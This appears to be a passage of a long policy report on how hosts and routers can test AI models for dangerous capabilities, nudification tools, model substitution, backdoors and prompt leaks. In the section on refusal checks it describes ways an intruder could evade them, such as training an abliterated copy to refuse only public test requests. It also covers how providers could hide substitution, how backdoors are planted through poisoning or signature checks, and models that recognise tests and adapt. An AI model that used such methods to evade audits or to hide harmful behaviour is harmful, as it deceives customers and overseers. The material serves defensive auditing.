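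CAISI sells no models, but it has a political interest in the results. The Trump administration's AI plan requires it to test Chinese systems, and when it published its DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A finding that Chinese models trail American ones suits that policy. Barry's estimate, which came from outside government, put the lag even longer, so it is less likely that CAISI exaggerated the gap.

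Z.ai has its own reasons to present the model as both powerful and safe. It did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's findings, and it does not seem to have publicly answered Anthropic's figures in detail.

### What a host knows on the day of release

Hosts compete to offer new models quickly, and independent test results come late. If Z.ai kept to its two-week timeline, it released the weights on about 28 August. CAISI's assessment appeared 20 days after that, Anthropic's after 32 days and the Japanese assessment after 63. A host that listed GLM-5.3 on the first day had Z.ai's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench, which measure capability, not how well the safeguards hold up.

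The smaller model reached customers with even less information. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that a model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter and other platforms before Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. Developers sometimes release a model under a code name to collect reactions. Customers who wanted to know whether anyone had tested it for dangerous abilities didn't know which developer to look up. Before accepting such a model, a router should at least get the developer's test results in confidence or run its own tests.

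Managed catalogues choose which models to list, so they have the best opportunity to test them beforehand. But customers can't assume that the cloud company has measured a listed model's dangerous capabilities or safeguards. AWS, whose rules for Bedrock don't define an unsafe model, has listed GLM-5.3. Catalogues could make their listings more informative by publishing which tests they ran on each model, when they ran them, and which filters were on.

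A large cloud company can't reasonably cite cost as a reason not to test. At $20.40 a run, the price of the Flash exploit, 410 runs would cost about $8,400. A repository with millions of models couldn't afford to spend that on every model, but it needs to run the full capability test only on the strongest original models. It can then check copies for missing refusals with a few hundred short requests.

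### A testing protocol

The following procedure tests hacking ability, for which public benchmarks exist. The same steps apply to biological or chemical weapons, but a host should leave the questions and the grading to a government institute or a specialist firm, because the correct answers are dangerous.

1. Before running anything, the host writes down which tests it will use, what results would make the model unsafe, and who will decide.
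2. It tests what its customers will get. A repository tests the downloaded weights without filters. A catalogue or inference provider tests its own endpoint, with its filters and settings. A router tests each provider's endpoint, because providers may run the same model differently.
3. It runs at least three comparison models under identical conditions: the predecessor, the most capable open-weight model already available, and a leading closed model.
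4. It measures capability with the safeguards off, in an isolated environment. Otherwise a refusal counts as a failure and the model looks less able than it is.
5. It measures safeguards with plain harmful requests, with publicly known ways round refusals, and with legitimate requests from defenders.
6. It uses at least 100 different hacking tasks, with several attempts at each, and about 300 harmful requests for each condition. When none of *n* independent attempts gets through, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, so 300 clean results put it below about 1%, and 30 only below about 10%.
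7. Someone reads the transcripts of the successful runs for memorised answers, and a sample of the failures for broken tools or signs that the model recognised the test.
8. A person with no stake in the listing repeats part of the test. The developer gets a short period to point out errors, and the host publishes the results but not the exploits.

The host counts a capability as present if the interval's lower limit is above the threshold, and as absent if its upper limit is below the threshold. If the threshold falls within the interval, the host runs more tasks.

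Suppose a host had set thresholds of 5% for complete exploits and 10% for requests that get past the safeguards. It would have to defend both numbers. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 exceeds the capability threshold, since the lower limit of its interval is 9.4%, or about 7% with the allowance for repeated tasks. Its safeguards fail the 10% threshold by a wide margin. On Anthropic's internal tasks, however, the capability result is inconclusive, because 4 successes out of 100 give an interval of about 1.6% to 9.8%, which includes 5%. A host that chose its benchmark after seeing the results could therefore accurately report either that GLM-5.3 had exceeded the capability threshold or that the evidence was inconclusive.

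## Finding and removing image tools that undress people

In the summer of 2026, anyone could still find image tools that undress people with a simple search on Hugging Face, although its policy forbids sexual content made without consent. These should be the easiest tools for a host to remove. A host can test whether an image editor undresses people by giving it one picture and one instruction and looking at the result, whereas measuring how much a language model would help a hacker takes a hundred tasks, several comparison models and someone to read the transcripts. The harm is also easier to judge. A working exploit may help a defender as well as an attacker, but a fake nude of a woman who never agreed to it has no defensive use, and she can recognise herself and complain.

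The tools are either general image editors or LoRAs. A general image editor changes whatever picture the user uploads, and undressing people may be one of many things it can do, so a host can recognise a dangerous editor only by testing it. A LoRA (short for "low-rank adaptation") is a small add-on file that adjusts an image model to produce something specific, often one person's likeness. In that case, the file's name usually identifies the person so that users can find it by searching.

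### The AI Forensics audit

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined the image editors in *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for AI Forensics. The non-profit's findings about Hugging Face's browser demos, called Spaces, made news that July. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested what the models could do, checked the apps' code for filters, and set up decoy apps to see what users asked for.

For the first test, the researchers opened the image-editing category on 25 June 2026 and identified the models behind the top Spaces. They gave each of nine models an AI-generated picture and the same six-word instruction to show the subject topless. They used AI-generated pictures to avoid undressing a real person. Seven models complied. The researchers didn't try to trick the models or reword the instruction, so the other two might also have complied with a different request.

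The nine editors were at the top of Hugging Face's default ranking, which sorts by "relevance". News reports often call them the most popular editors on the site, but that may not be the same thing. They were not a random sample, so the result does not give the share of all editors that undress people. Even nine random picks would have left that share anywhere between about 45% and 94%. The result does show that a visitor who started at the top of the list would soon have reached a model that complied. However, the researchers prompted the models, and the author of a Space can add a filter around a model.

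Few Spaces had safety checks. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 generative tasks and used a language model to read the source code of those that produce images or video. There were nearly 500 of these, according to a letter from Senator Margaret Hassan published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). About 3% had code that checked the output, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. Most of those with a check used the one that comes with Stable Diffusion, a well-known open image generator. It looks for sexually explicit content and returns an error message instead of the picture.

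The 3% is therefore a share of well-liked image and video apps in general, many of which may not be usable for undressing people. It also counts only filters that the app's author wrote into the code, so a Space could look unprotected even if it sends its requests to an outside service that filters them.

The decoys were image-editing Spaces that never produced an image. Users uploaded a picture, typed a request and got a generic error, while the researchers recorded what they had asked for. In one week the decoys drew 1,081 submissions in 33 languages, not counting duplicates. The percentages from the audit have several different bases, which are easy to mix up:

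| Finding | Share | Share of what | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that undressed the person | 7 of 9 | Models behind the top-ranked editing Spaces | 7 |
| Spaces that checked their output | 3% | Well-liked Spaces that produce images or video | 15 |
| Sexual requests | 73% | All submissions to the decoys | 790 |
| Requests to undress or sexualise the person pictured | 83% | Sexual requests | 655 |
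| Women among the people pictured | 95% | Requests to undress or sexualise someone | 620 |
| Requests that targeted a minor | 6.7% | Sexual requests | 53 |
| Requests about recognisable people | 3.6% | All submissions | 39 |

Multiplying the 73% by the 83% shows that about 61% of everything people sent to an ordinary-looking image editor was an attempt to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. This is perhaps the most useful figure, though the report does not include it.

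These figures count submissions. To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or network addresses, so they can't tell whether 1,000 requests came from 1,000 people or from 50 people who sent 20 each. The error message may have raised the count, because someone who saw it could reword the request and try again, and removing duplicates would not catch the new wording. A language model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand but don't report an error rate.

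Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. That is reasonable in comparison with Spaces that do advertise it, but less clear for ordinary image editors. According to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, ChatGPT and Gemini have safeguards against sexual edits. People who want those edits therefore have a reason to try Hugging Face, while someone who wants to remove a background can use any of these tools. A new and unknown Space might attract an unusually large share of people whom other tools have turned away.

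The decoy measured demand but not harm, since nobody received an image and the researchers could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated. But seven of the nine models behind the leading editors complied with a plain request, so many of the decoy's users could presumably have got the image they wanted from another Space.

### Hugging Face's response

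According to GZH's *Plataforma Hugging Face é acusada de hospedar modelos de IA* (2026), Hugging Face told the news agency AFP that it took the report seriously and would act under its existing moderation practices if the report had identified failures. The company also objected to "inaccurate" claims that it systematically lacked moderation, and to methods that produce many false positives and misrepresent the site as a whole.

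The objection about false positives is weak against the test of nine models, where the researchers looked at the results themselves. It is stronger against a search of the whole site. As an invented example, suppose that 5,000 of Hugging Face's 2.9 million models were made to undress real people, and that an automatic detector caught 90% of them but also flagged 1% of the harmless ones. It would find 4,500 bad models and wrongly flag about 29,000 harmless ones, more than six for every bad model found. If the host first narrowed the search to 50,000 image add-ons that included the same 5,000, the detector would wrongly flag only about 450. A host that complains of false positives can usually reduce them by searching a smaller group.

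According to Hassan's letter, which draws on reporting by WIRED, the company also acknowledged a "gap" in some image-editing developers' use of safeguards and maintained that it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the platform. Hassan asked the company to provide, by 20 August, the specific technical limits and the number of Spaces it had removed. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content.

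Paul Bouchaud disagreed about what was possible, and told WIRED that Hugging Face "can easily filter" what goes into and comes out of a system. "Easily" is probably too strong for all 1.5 million Spaces, because each Space is a program written by its author and one filter will not fit every program. But Hugging Face doesn't need to filter Spaces that have nothing to do with images. It could require a working output check on any image editor it runs for the public, starting with the few at the top of its own ranking.

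A host could also test the apps and leave the filtering to their developers. On 5 August 2026, a week after the audit, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that automatically checks whether an app can make images that undress people. The group ran it on Hugging Face Spaces and reported finding apps that could. A host would want to know how often the tool flags harmless apps before relying on it, but the prototype weakens the argument that nothing can be done at scale.

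The Next Web sets out the opposing argument that a repository neither builds these tools nor sells them for this purpose, and that holding it responsible would also make GitHub or any cloud company responsible for its users' behaviour. On this view, the safeguard belongs in the model and in the law. This is a fair defence for a file that someone downloads and runs at home, but a much weaker one for a Space, because Hugging Face's machines produce the picture. Bouchaud told AFP that anyone without technical knowledge could type a command and get the image, and the hosted app makes that possible.

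### Models of named people

A host can find many nudification LoRAs without running them. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user who offered more than a dozen LoRAs for making fake nudes of prominent people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and one of America's top judges. The LoRAs had no age check, and their filenames showed that the user meant them for an image model used mainly for pornography.

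A reviewer could have found all this evidence of purpose in the account's list of files. Transformer sent Hugging Face all the links and got no comment before publication. Transformer also rechecked the accounts from its 2025 investigation of similar models of actresses and other celebrities. Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files, but most of the accounts still seemed to exist.

The company appears to rely heavily on outsiders to find such material. When Transformer asked about it in 2025, the head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines. She also invited people to report what they found, but did not answer when asked further whether the company searched for it proactively. Victims can't report a model they don't know about, and the people who use it have no reason to tell them.

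Most victims are not famous. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 Oxford study, examined two of the largest open model repositories, Civitai and Hugging Face. It counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The targets ranged from global celebrities to people with small Instagram accounts. A summary of the study by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, adds that 96% of the models targeted women and that making one takes little time or computing power.

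The researchers found the models through their names, descriptions and tags, so they would have missed a model with a neutral name. They could also have included one that puts an actor in a space suit, since a deepfake need not be sexual. Many of the models were evidently intended to make intimate images, although the sites' terms forbade it.

### Civitai and the payment companies

In May 2025, the month the Oxford study appeared, Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors. Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models, more than the study had counted on both sites combined, perhaps because Civitai could also identify models with little public description.

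Payment processors can threaten the income of a whole site, a power that victims and most regulators lack. A woman who complains may get only one file removed. Processors also don't have to show that any particular model is illegal, which may help explain why Civitai adopted such a broad rule. The pressure doesn't work equally well on every host. A repository that gives files away and earns its money from other services has less to lose by keeping any one model, although a processor could still threaten those services.

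By July 2025, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 Civitai models that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face, roughly a tenth of the number Civitai deleted. People may have saved the most popular models first, in which case the re-uploads restored more than a tenth of the use. Nobody seems to have counted the copies on smaller sites or in private collections. Still, most of the deleted models do not appear to have resurfaced on Hugging Face, even though it was the obvious place to put them.

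*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) suggests that hosts can make a difference. It finds that a small number of models, including the Wan 2.x family, produce a disproportionate share of sexual AI video, and that a few platforms, including Civitai, distribute most of the variants. It describes a supply chain in which thousands of people modify models and millions use them, but only tens of platforms distribute them. A regulator or payment company can deal with that many platforms. Dealing with them one at a time is less effective because models can move. After the Civitai ban, some moved to Hugging Face, which had no comparable ban on likenesses.

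### What each remedy can reach

Because filters work only on apps that the host runs, some remedies are not available for downloads:

| Remedy | Files for download | Apps on the host's machines | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the file or app | Yes | Yes | Copies that people already have |
| Filter users' requests | No | Yes | Indirect wording |
| Check pictures before returning them | No | Yes | Abusive pictures without nudity |
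| Ban certain names, tags and descriptions | Yes | Yes | Tools with neutral names |
| Try the tool on a test picture | Yes, but the host must run the model itself | Yes | Results that need a different instruction |

AI Forensics recommends filtering both requests and outputs, and the decoy data supports doing both. A list of forbidden English words would do poorly against requests in 33 languages. An output check doesn't depend on language, but a check for nudity would pass some abusive pictures. Silvia Semenzin told WIRED that the abuse could involve removing a Muslim woman's hijab. If a request filter stopped 80% of the 655 or so attempts to undress or sexualise someone, and an output check stopped 90% of the rest, about 13 would get through. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the two filters fail on unrelated requests.

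An output check for nudity can't determine whether the person pictured consented, so it would also block an adult from making nude images from her own photographs. That seems a minor drawback for an app that accepts any photograph from any visitor. Bouchaud and Semenzin don't object to AI-made pornography as such, and a host could allow it in apps that don't accept uploaded photographs. This would block most of the requests the decoys received, though such apps could still depict celebrities whose likenesses the model has learned.

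Filtering also lets ordinary users keep using an editor. More than a quarter of the decoy submissions were for everyday tasks such as restoring an old picture, which removing the app would also prevent. Hosts don't have this option with a downloadable file.

Rules about names can be applied to both files and apps, but Apple and Google have run into the limits of such rules in their app stores. Both companies have begun to remove apps that advertise undressing. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested ordinary face-swapping apps that remained, which typically promise to make the user's friends laugh. Indicator reports that 109 of the 155 apps tested could make fake nudes and another 16 refused only some attempts, so at most 30 refused every time.

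Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suspected that uploaders of LoRAs had also realised what would attract moderators' attention. He told WIRED that dozens of models on Hugging Face still named real people, but that their sample pictures had gone from topless to suggestive, with bare shoulders and skimpy tops.

Civitai's broader rule handles this better because it applies regardless of what a model's samples show. Hugging Face has occasionally claimed a similar power. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that when the company took down models of the Chinese leader, a co-founder cited both the software licence and a rule against impersonation without consent. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. If Hugging Face has such a rule, it covers every LoRA in Transformer's report, and the company would not need to prove that anyone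 intended to make nudes. Applying the rule consistently would also remove a lot of political satire, so a host might reasonably limit it to LoRAs with some sign of sexual use, such as a pornographic base model, tag or sample.

A repository could go further and remove the general image models that both the editors and the LoRAs depend on. Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face after IEEE Spectrum asked why the site still hosted it. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down and referred the magazine to Runway, another AI company. Removing a base model affects everyone who uses it for harmless pictures, and anyone who already has the file can still use it to make images that undress people.

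Testing works well for image editors, and a host can easily repeat AI Forensics' test with an AI-generated picture of an adult. It should not test a LoRA of a real woman this way, because a successful test would create another fake nude of her. The host has to judge the LoRA from its filename, sample images and base model alone.

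## Checking from outside which model is served and what it hides

A host that tests a model on its own machines knows which file it tested, but a router or customer sees only the text that an endpoint returns. Neither can tell just by reading it whether the provider is running the model it named, whether that model behaves differently in rare situations, or whether the provider keeps its promises about the requests it receives.

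Altered models and leaked requests need separate checks. Prime Intellect served an altered model for two days in November 2026 but found no evidence that customers' requests had leaked, so a check for leaks would have missed the problem. ENTER.CO, a technology news site, reports that another inference provider, Novita, had for months sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself. Customers presumably got answers from the right model, so a check on the model would have missed that a company they had not chosen was receiving their prompts.

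### The altered model at Prime Intellect

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one named at the endpoint, whether by intent, error or attack. In an attack on Prime Intellect, an intruder's abliterated copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered requests in place of the original for a little over 53 hours, from 01:24 UTC on 8 November until 06:35 on 10 November. The intruder changed only the weights, not the chat template, the serving configuration or the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers a model reads.

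Prime Intellect published its notice on 19 November. It contacted the affected customers and advised those who depended on the model's refusals to review the answers they had received. Customers needed their own records to do this, because the company logs no requests and had no copy of the answers. The company examined the disks and memory of every machine involved to look for leaks, and recovered each version of the intruder's proxy, a program that relayed traffic. The notice does not explain how the company discovered the substitution.

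Regular ability tests would not have caught the copy, but regular refusal tests would have. On JailbreakBench, the original refused 98 of 100 harmful requests and the copy 1 of 100. Suppose that a router sends three of these requests to the endpoint every hour and raises an alarm if the model refuses fewer than two. If the answers are independent, the chances of a mistake are:

- False alarm with the original model: 3 × 0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%
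- Missed alarm with the altered copy: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

The first check after the swap would almost certainly have caught it, so the copy would have run for about an hour instead of 53 hours. The router would also get about ten false alarms a year from 8,760 checks. It could rule each one out by sending ten more requests, since the original would refuse nearly all of them and the copy almost none.

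The choice of requests greatly affects the rate of false alarms. The original model refused only 198 of 240 requests on HarmBench. With three random requests from that set, the same rule would give a false alarm about 8% of the time, or about twice a day. But the 42 requests that the original answered are probably much the same ones each time. A router could send the whole set to a trusted copy of the model several times and use only the requests that it always refuses.

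### When a refusal check fails

The calculation assumes that the altered copy answers every request. Prime Intellect writes that the intruder replaced "a deployment" behind the endpoint, and a busy endpoint may have several. If the copy handled a random quarter of requests, each hourly check would have about a 17% chance of raising an alarm, and the router would still have a 99% chance of catching the copy within a day. If the copy handled only 5%, the chance would fall to 1.3% per check, and the router would have about an even chance of detecting it within 53 hours. Detection would be less likely if the provider always sent the router's test account to the same unaffected machine.

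An intruder could also prepare for the check, because the standard test sets are public. They could train an abliterated copy to refuse exactly those requests and comply with everything else, or use a proxy to recognise the test requests and pass them to the original model. Prime Intellect doesn't report that its intruder did either. To make this harder, a router can write its own requests, reword them often, and send them from accounts that look like any other customer's. The router should get the provider's general permission, because harmful requests may break the provider's terms, but should not disclose the accounts or the wording.

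A refusal check also can't detect a cheaper model that has its own refusal training. If the provider filters out harmful requests before they reach the model, the check measures the filter, which would keep working if someone replaced the weights.

The provider can check more simply by comparing a checksum of the weights it is running with the checksum of the file it meant to load. A checksum is a short number that changes if any part of the file changes. An intruder who controls the machine could fake the result, so the provider should run the comparison from a separate machine. Outsiders can't do this because they never see the file.

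### Substitution to save money

A provider has a commercial motive to substitute a smaller or older model, which costs less to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) analyses how a dishonest provider might avoid detection. It could serve a quantized copy, with weights rounded to save memory, or send only a random share of requests to the cheaper model. It could recognise benchmark questions and use the genuine model only for those. It could also return less information with each answer, leaving an auditor less to compare.

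A simple ability test can detect some crude substitutions. The security firm Kaspersky writes that Google's Gemini 2.5 answered over 83% of complex medical queries correctly when researchers contacted it directly, but only 37% through various rogue proxies. A customer can detect a gap that large with about 20 questions. Flagging any service that gets 12 or fewer right carries about a 1.3% chance of wrongly accusing an honest service and about a 1% chance of missing a bad one.

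Services that run a different model from the one they charge for may be fairly common at the cheap end of the market. gogoduck912, a personal blog, describes an audit of 17 popular services that resold access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus for a fraction of the official price. According to the blog, nearly half were not running the model they charged for. The account is secondhand and covers unusually cheap resellers, so the figure shouldn't be applied to established inference providers.

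When the substitute is almost as good as the original, the auditor has to compare the wording of many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) set out a method for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are. A simple measure counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. The auditor then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

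MMD² = (average similarity among the endpoint's answers) + (average similarity among the trusted copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If both groups come from the same model with the same settings, answers from different groups are about as similar as answers from one group, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large the result can get by chance, the auditor mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, and repeats the calculation many times. An endpoint fails if its result is larger than, say, 95% of those from the random splits.

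Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77% across various kinds of altered model when it used an average of ten answers per prompt, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published.

### Honest reasons for different answers

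The providers of those 11 endpoints may not have been cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers choose many settings themselves, often without documenting them. These include penalties for repetition, a default instruction added to every request, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. An auditor who compares the endpoint with a single trusted setup can mistake a difference in any of these settings for a different model. A fairer test would check whether *any* reasonable setup of the named model could have produced the answers.

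*API-TAIL* proposes an audit that needs only the returned text and a copy of the weights of the model the host claims to serve. The auditor runs that model on each answer and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each word. Words that the model would almost never have chosen suggest that another model wrote the answer. Since a higher temperature makes unlikely words more common, the auditor has to allow for the endpoint's temperature first. The audit works only for open-weight models, because the auditor can't get the weights of closed ones.

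The paper focuses on providers that use a substitute model for only a small share of answers, which still saves money and is much harder to detect. If a provider substitutes 5% of answers at random, an auditor needs 59 answers for a 95% chance of receiving at least one from the substitute. The auditor must then recognise it among 58 genuine ones.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often honest changes set off a different audit, called IRIS. The audit estimates what share of an endpoint's answers came from another model and raises a flag if the share looks too high:

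| Change to the endpoint | Estimated share from another model | Audits that raised a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different temperature | 4% | 8% |
| Much higher temperature | 11% | 30% |
| Temperature of zero | 30% | 60% |
| Different reasoning effort | 14% | 61% |
| Different model for every answer | 53% | 78% |

The paper stresses the large contrast between the results for a slightly different temperature and those for a different model. But changing the reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model works before answering, set off the audit nearly as often as a real substitution. The estimates are also rough, since the one in the last row should have been 100%.

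If 10 of 100 endpoints serve the wrong model, the audit would flag about 8 of them. It would also flag about 7 of the 90 that serve the right model if their temperature differs slightly from the reference, so roughly half of its flags would be correct. If those 90 differ in reasoning effort instead, it would flag about 55 of them, and only one flag in eight would be correct. A router should therefore ask a flagged provider for its settings and repeat the audit with the same settings before drawing a conclusion.

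Some services are even harder to audit because users can't control the sampling or repeat a prompt under fixed conditions. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes auditing these services through the short reasoning summaries that some models display. According to the paper, methods that depend only on output style are fragile against realistic substitution.

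None of these methods is a natural choice for detecting abliteration. A copy that has lost only its refusals may answer ordinary questions in nearly the same words as the original, so an auditor who sends only those questions could easily miss the change. An audit should include some requests that the genuine model refuses.

Customers can simplify these checks by staying with one provider, so that they aren't comparing a different company's settings each time. This matters especially to researchers, since a change of provider halfway through an experiment can be mistaken for an experimental result. In LessWrong's discussion of unpinned OpenRouter providers, one participant had Claude review what ten providers disclosed about the models they served, and it found gaps at all ten. Another participant called the review "slop", partly because it marked Anthropic down for not promising in writing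 that a dated model would never change. The critic is probably right that Anthropic is unlikely to swap a model secretly, but a written promise would still be useful if an error or an intruder changed the model.

### Backdoors and the limits of outside testing

Even when an endpoint serves the model it names, that model can contain a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a programming model might write secure code except when the request mentions a certain company.

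An attacker doesn't need to control much of the training data to plant a backdoor. In a 2025 study by Anthropic and partners, 250 poisoned documents were enough. More importantly, the number hardly grew with the model's size, so a large training set gives less protection than one would expect. Polygraf AI's *AI Supply Chain Security* overstates this result when it claims that 250 documents are enough "no matter how large the model". The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have, and the backdoor only made models produce gibberish.

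Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to find by testing. Their main construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a hidden signature check to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories (such as loan applications to approve or reject). If an input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester would in effect have to forge a signature to find any input on which the two models differ.

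The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most internet security also depends on. It also assumes that the tester has a realistic amount of computing power and can only send inputs and see answers. Someone who could inspect the model might notice the signature check.

The paper also describes a second backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data, but only for a particular, much simpler way of training a model. This result assumes that a mathematical problem related to modern cryptography is hard to solve. Neither result shows that language models in use contain such backdoors, or that a detector must fail on an ordinary one. The first result does show that no amount of outside testing can certify that a model has no backdoor.

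Even much simpler backdoors are hard to find by chance. If a trigger turns up once in 100,000 ordinary prompts, a tester needs about 300,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, because the chance that *n* prompts all miss it is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. At the rate of the hourly refusal check, this would take more than 11 years. A large host could send that many prompts in a day, but somebody would also have to recognise a bad answer among the 300,000, and it might be a single insecure line in a working program.

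Customers would meet the same trigger much sooner, about 100 times a day at an endpoint that handles ten million prompts daily. A host may therefore learn more from a good system for customers to report strange answers than from random testing. Such reports don't help with a trigger chosen so that nobody meets it by accident. Five random words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10²⁰ different sequences, and only the attacker knows which one is the trigger.

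OpenAI reports, in a story listed by AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, that newer models increasingly detect tests and adapt their answers. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### What access to the weights adds

Testers with the weights can do considerably better. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting known errors in the system that scores answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Four teams are too few to measure how much this access helps, and a host seldom has the training data. But the aim affected many of the model's answers, so it should have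 been easier to notice from outside than a backdoor with a rare trigger.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for backdoors built at Microsoft. The scanner relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training text and searches them for possible triggers. It then tests whether each candidate changes the model's internal activity and answers in the way that backdoors typically do.

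The scanner identified 36 of 41 models that the researchers had trained to produce a fixed sentence in response to a trigger, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. This is a good result for a tool that isn't given the trigger. However, 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a true rate as high as 21% would be compatible with this result. Even a 1% rate would produce far too many false alarms on a site the size of Hugging Face. The scanner also works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that inserts varied flaws into code is harder for it to detect.

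For now, such a scanner suits a managed catalogue considering a few dozen models better than a repository that wants to check everything. A router can use it on an open-weight model by downloading and scanning the published weights, then auditing each endpoint to see whether it serves those weights. These checks could still miss a tampered copy. The intruder at Prime Intellect installed a copy that behaved very differently when asked for something harmful. If that copy had instead had a rare trigger, the scan would have covered only the clean original, and the audit would probably have found nothing unusual.

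Hidden behaviour can also sit outside the weights, as in the malicious chat templates found in November. ControlPlane's *Tampered Tokenizers* warns that someone can tamper with a tokenizer in any of the common model formats, and that the change carries over into models trained from the altered one. A tampered tokenizer is easier to deal with than a backdoor in the weights, because it is a fairly small file that a host can compare directly with the original developer's version. The host can then ask the uploader to explain any difference.

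### Two million planted secrets

Even a perfect audit of the model doesn't show where a customer's prompts go. To find out, HD Moore, the chief research officer of Dragos, and his team planted canary tokens in nearly two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. A canary token is a unique fake link or credential whose later use proves that someone read the request containing it. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, Moore sent each token in only one request to one provider. The team could therefore trace any token that turned up to the request it came from.

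They found signs that attackers had broken into at least three hosting providers. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes the worst case, in which the attackers stole a couple of hundred keys to Amazon Web Services accounts, tested some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests. The attackers searched the accounts for stored files and passwords, tried to activate models on Amazon Bedrock, and added their own users so they could get back in. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that none of the three providers knew of the breach until Dragos told them.

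The tokens also gave clues about where in a provider's system the theft took place. Attackers used secrets from some requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. According to UA.News, Moore concluded that the attackers were copying data where requests entered the provider's systems. Inspecting the model or the software that runs it would not have revealed the copying.

Some leaks happened without a break-in, because resellers in one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging features. Moore traced these leaks by sending identical requests for the same model through different resellers and noting which routes led to someone using the secrets in the requests. A request may pass through several companies, so one leaked secret doesn't show which was responsible, but comparing routes that differ in only one company can narrow it down.

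### Privacy settings that did not hold

Many providers offer Zero Data Retention, a promise not to store a customer's requests or the answers. Dragos found that the setting often failed to prevent access. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened links planted in more than half of the requests sent to the laboratory's models between July and October, and in about two-thirds of those marked as private, so the setting evidently gave no protection there. Requests sent through some American providers that resold the laboratory's models had the same result.

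Cybernews quotes Moore as saying that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". A router can keep its promise to store nothing while the provider behind it, or a company behind that provider, stores everything. Customers often can't find out who those companies are. Under30CEO reports that the researchers mapped about 2,000 routes by studying error messages and how services fetched images, and that hundreds of those routes included a system they could not identify.

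A visit to a link is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the use of a key, because nobody has a legitimate reason to log in with a stranger's credentials. A visit shows that the link went somewhere the customer didn't expect, but an automatic program may have opened it, perhaps to scan for dangerous websites or to collect training data. In at least one case, people seem to have seen a link, because it ended up in an internal company chat in China.

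Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* cautions that the study does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations. The number of stolen keys doesn't give a rate of theft either, since the researchers can count only the keys that somebody tried to use, and an attacker may copy thousands of prompts without using the credentials in them.

A provider with no activated tokens is therefore not necessarily safe, and the strength of this evidence depends on the kind of leak. If a company automatically opens half of the links it receives, five planted links have a 97% chance of revealing it. But a router needs about 300 keys for a 95% chance of detecting a careful thief who tries only one stolen key in a hundred. The router also has to wait for results. Techno-Science reports that someone first opened one link, from China, 24 days after the researchers sent it, and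 Cybernews mentions links that people or programs visited months later.

### What OpenRouter did

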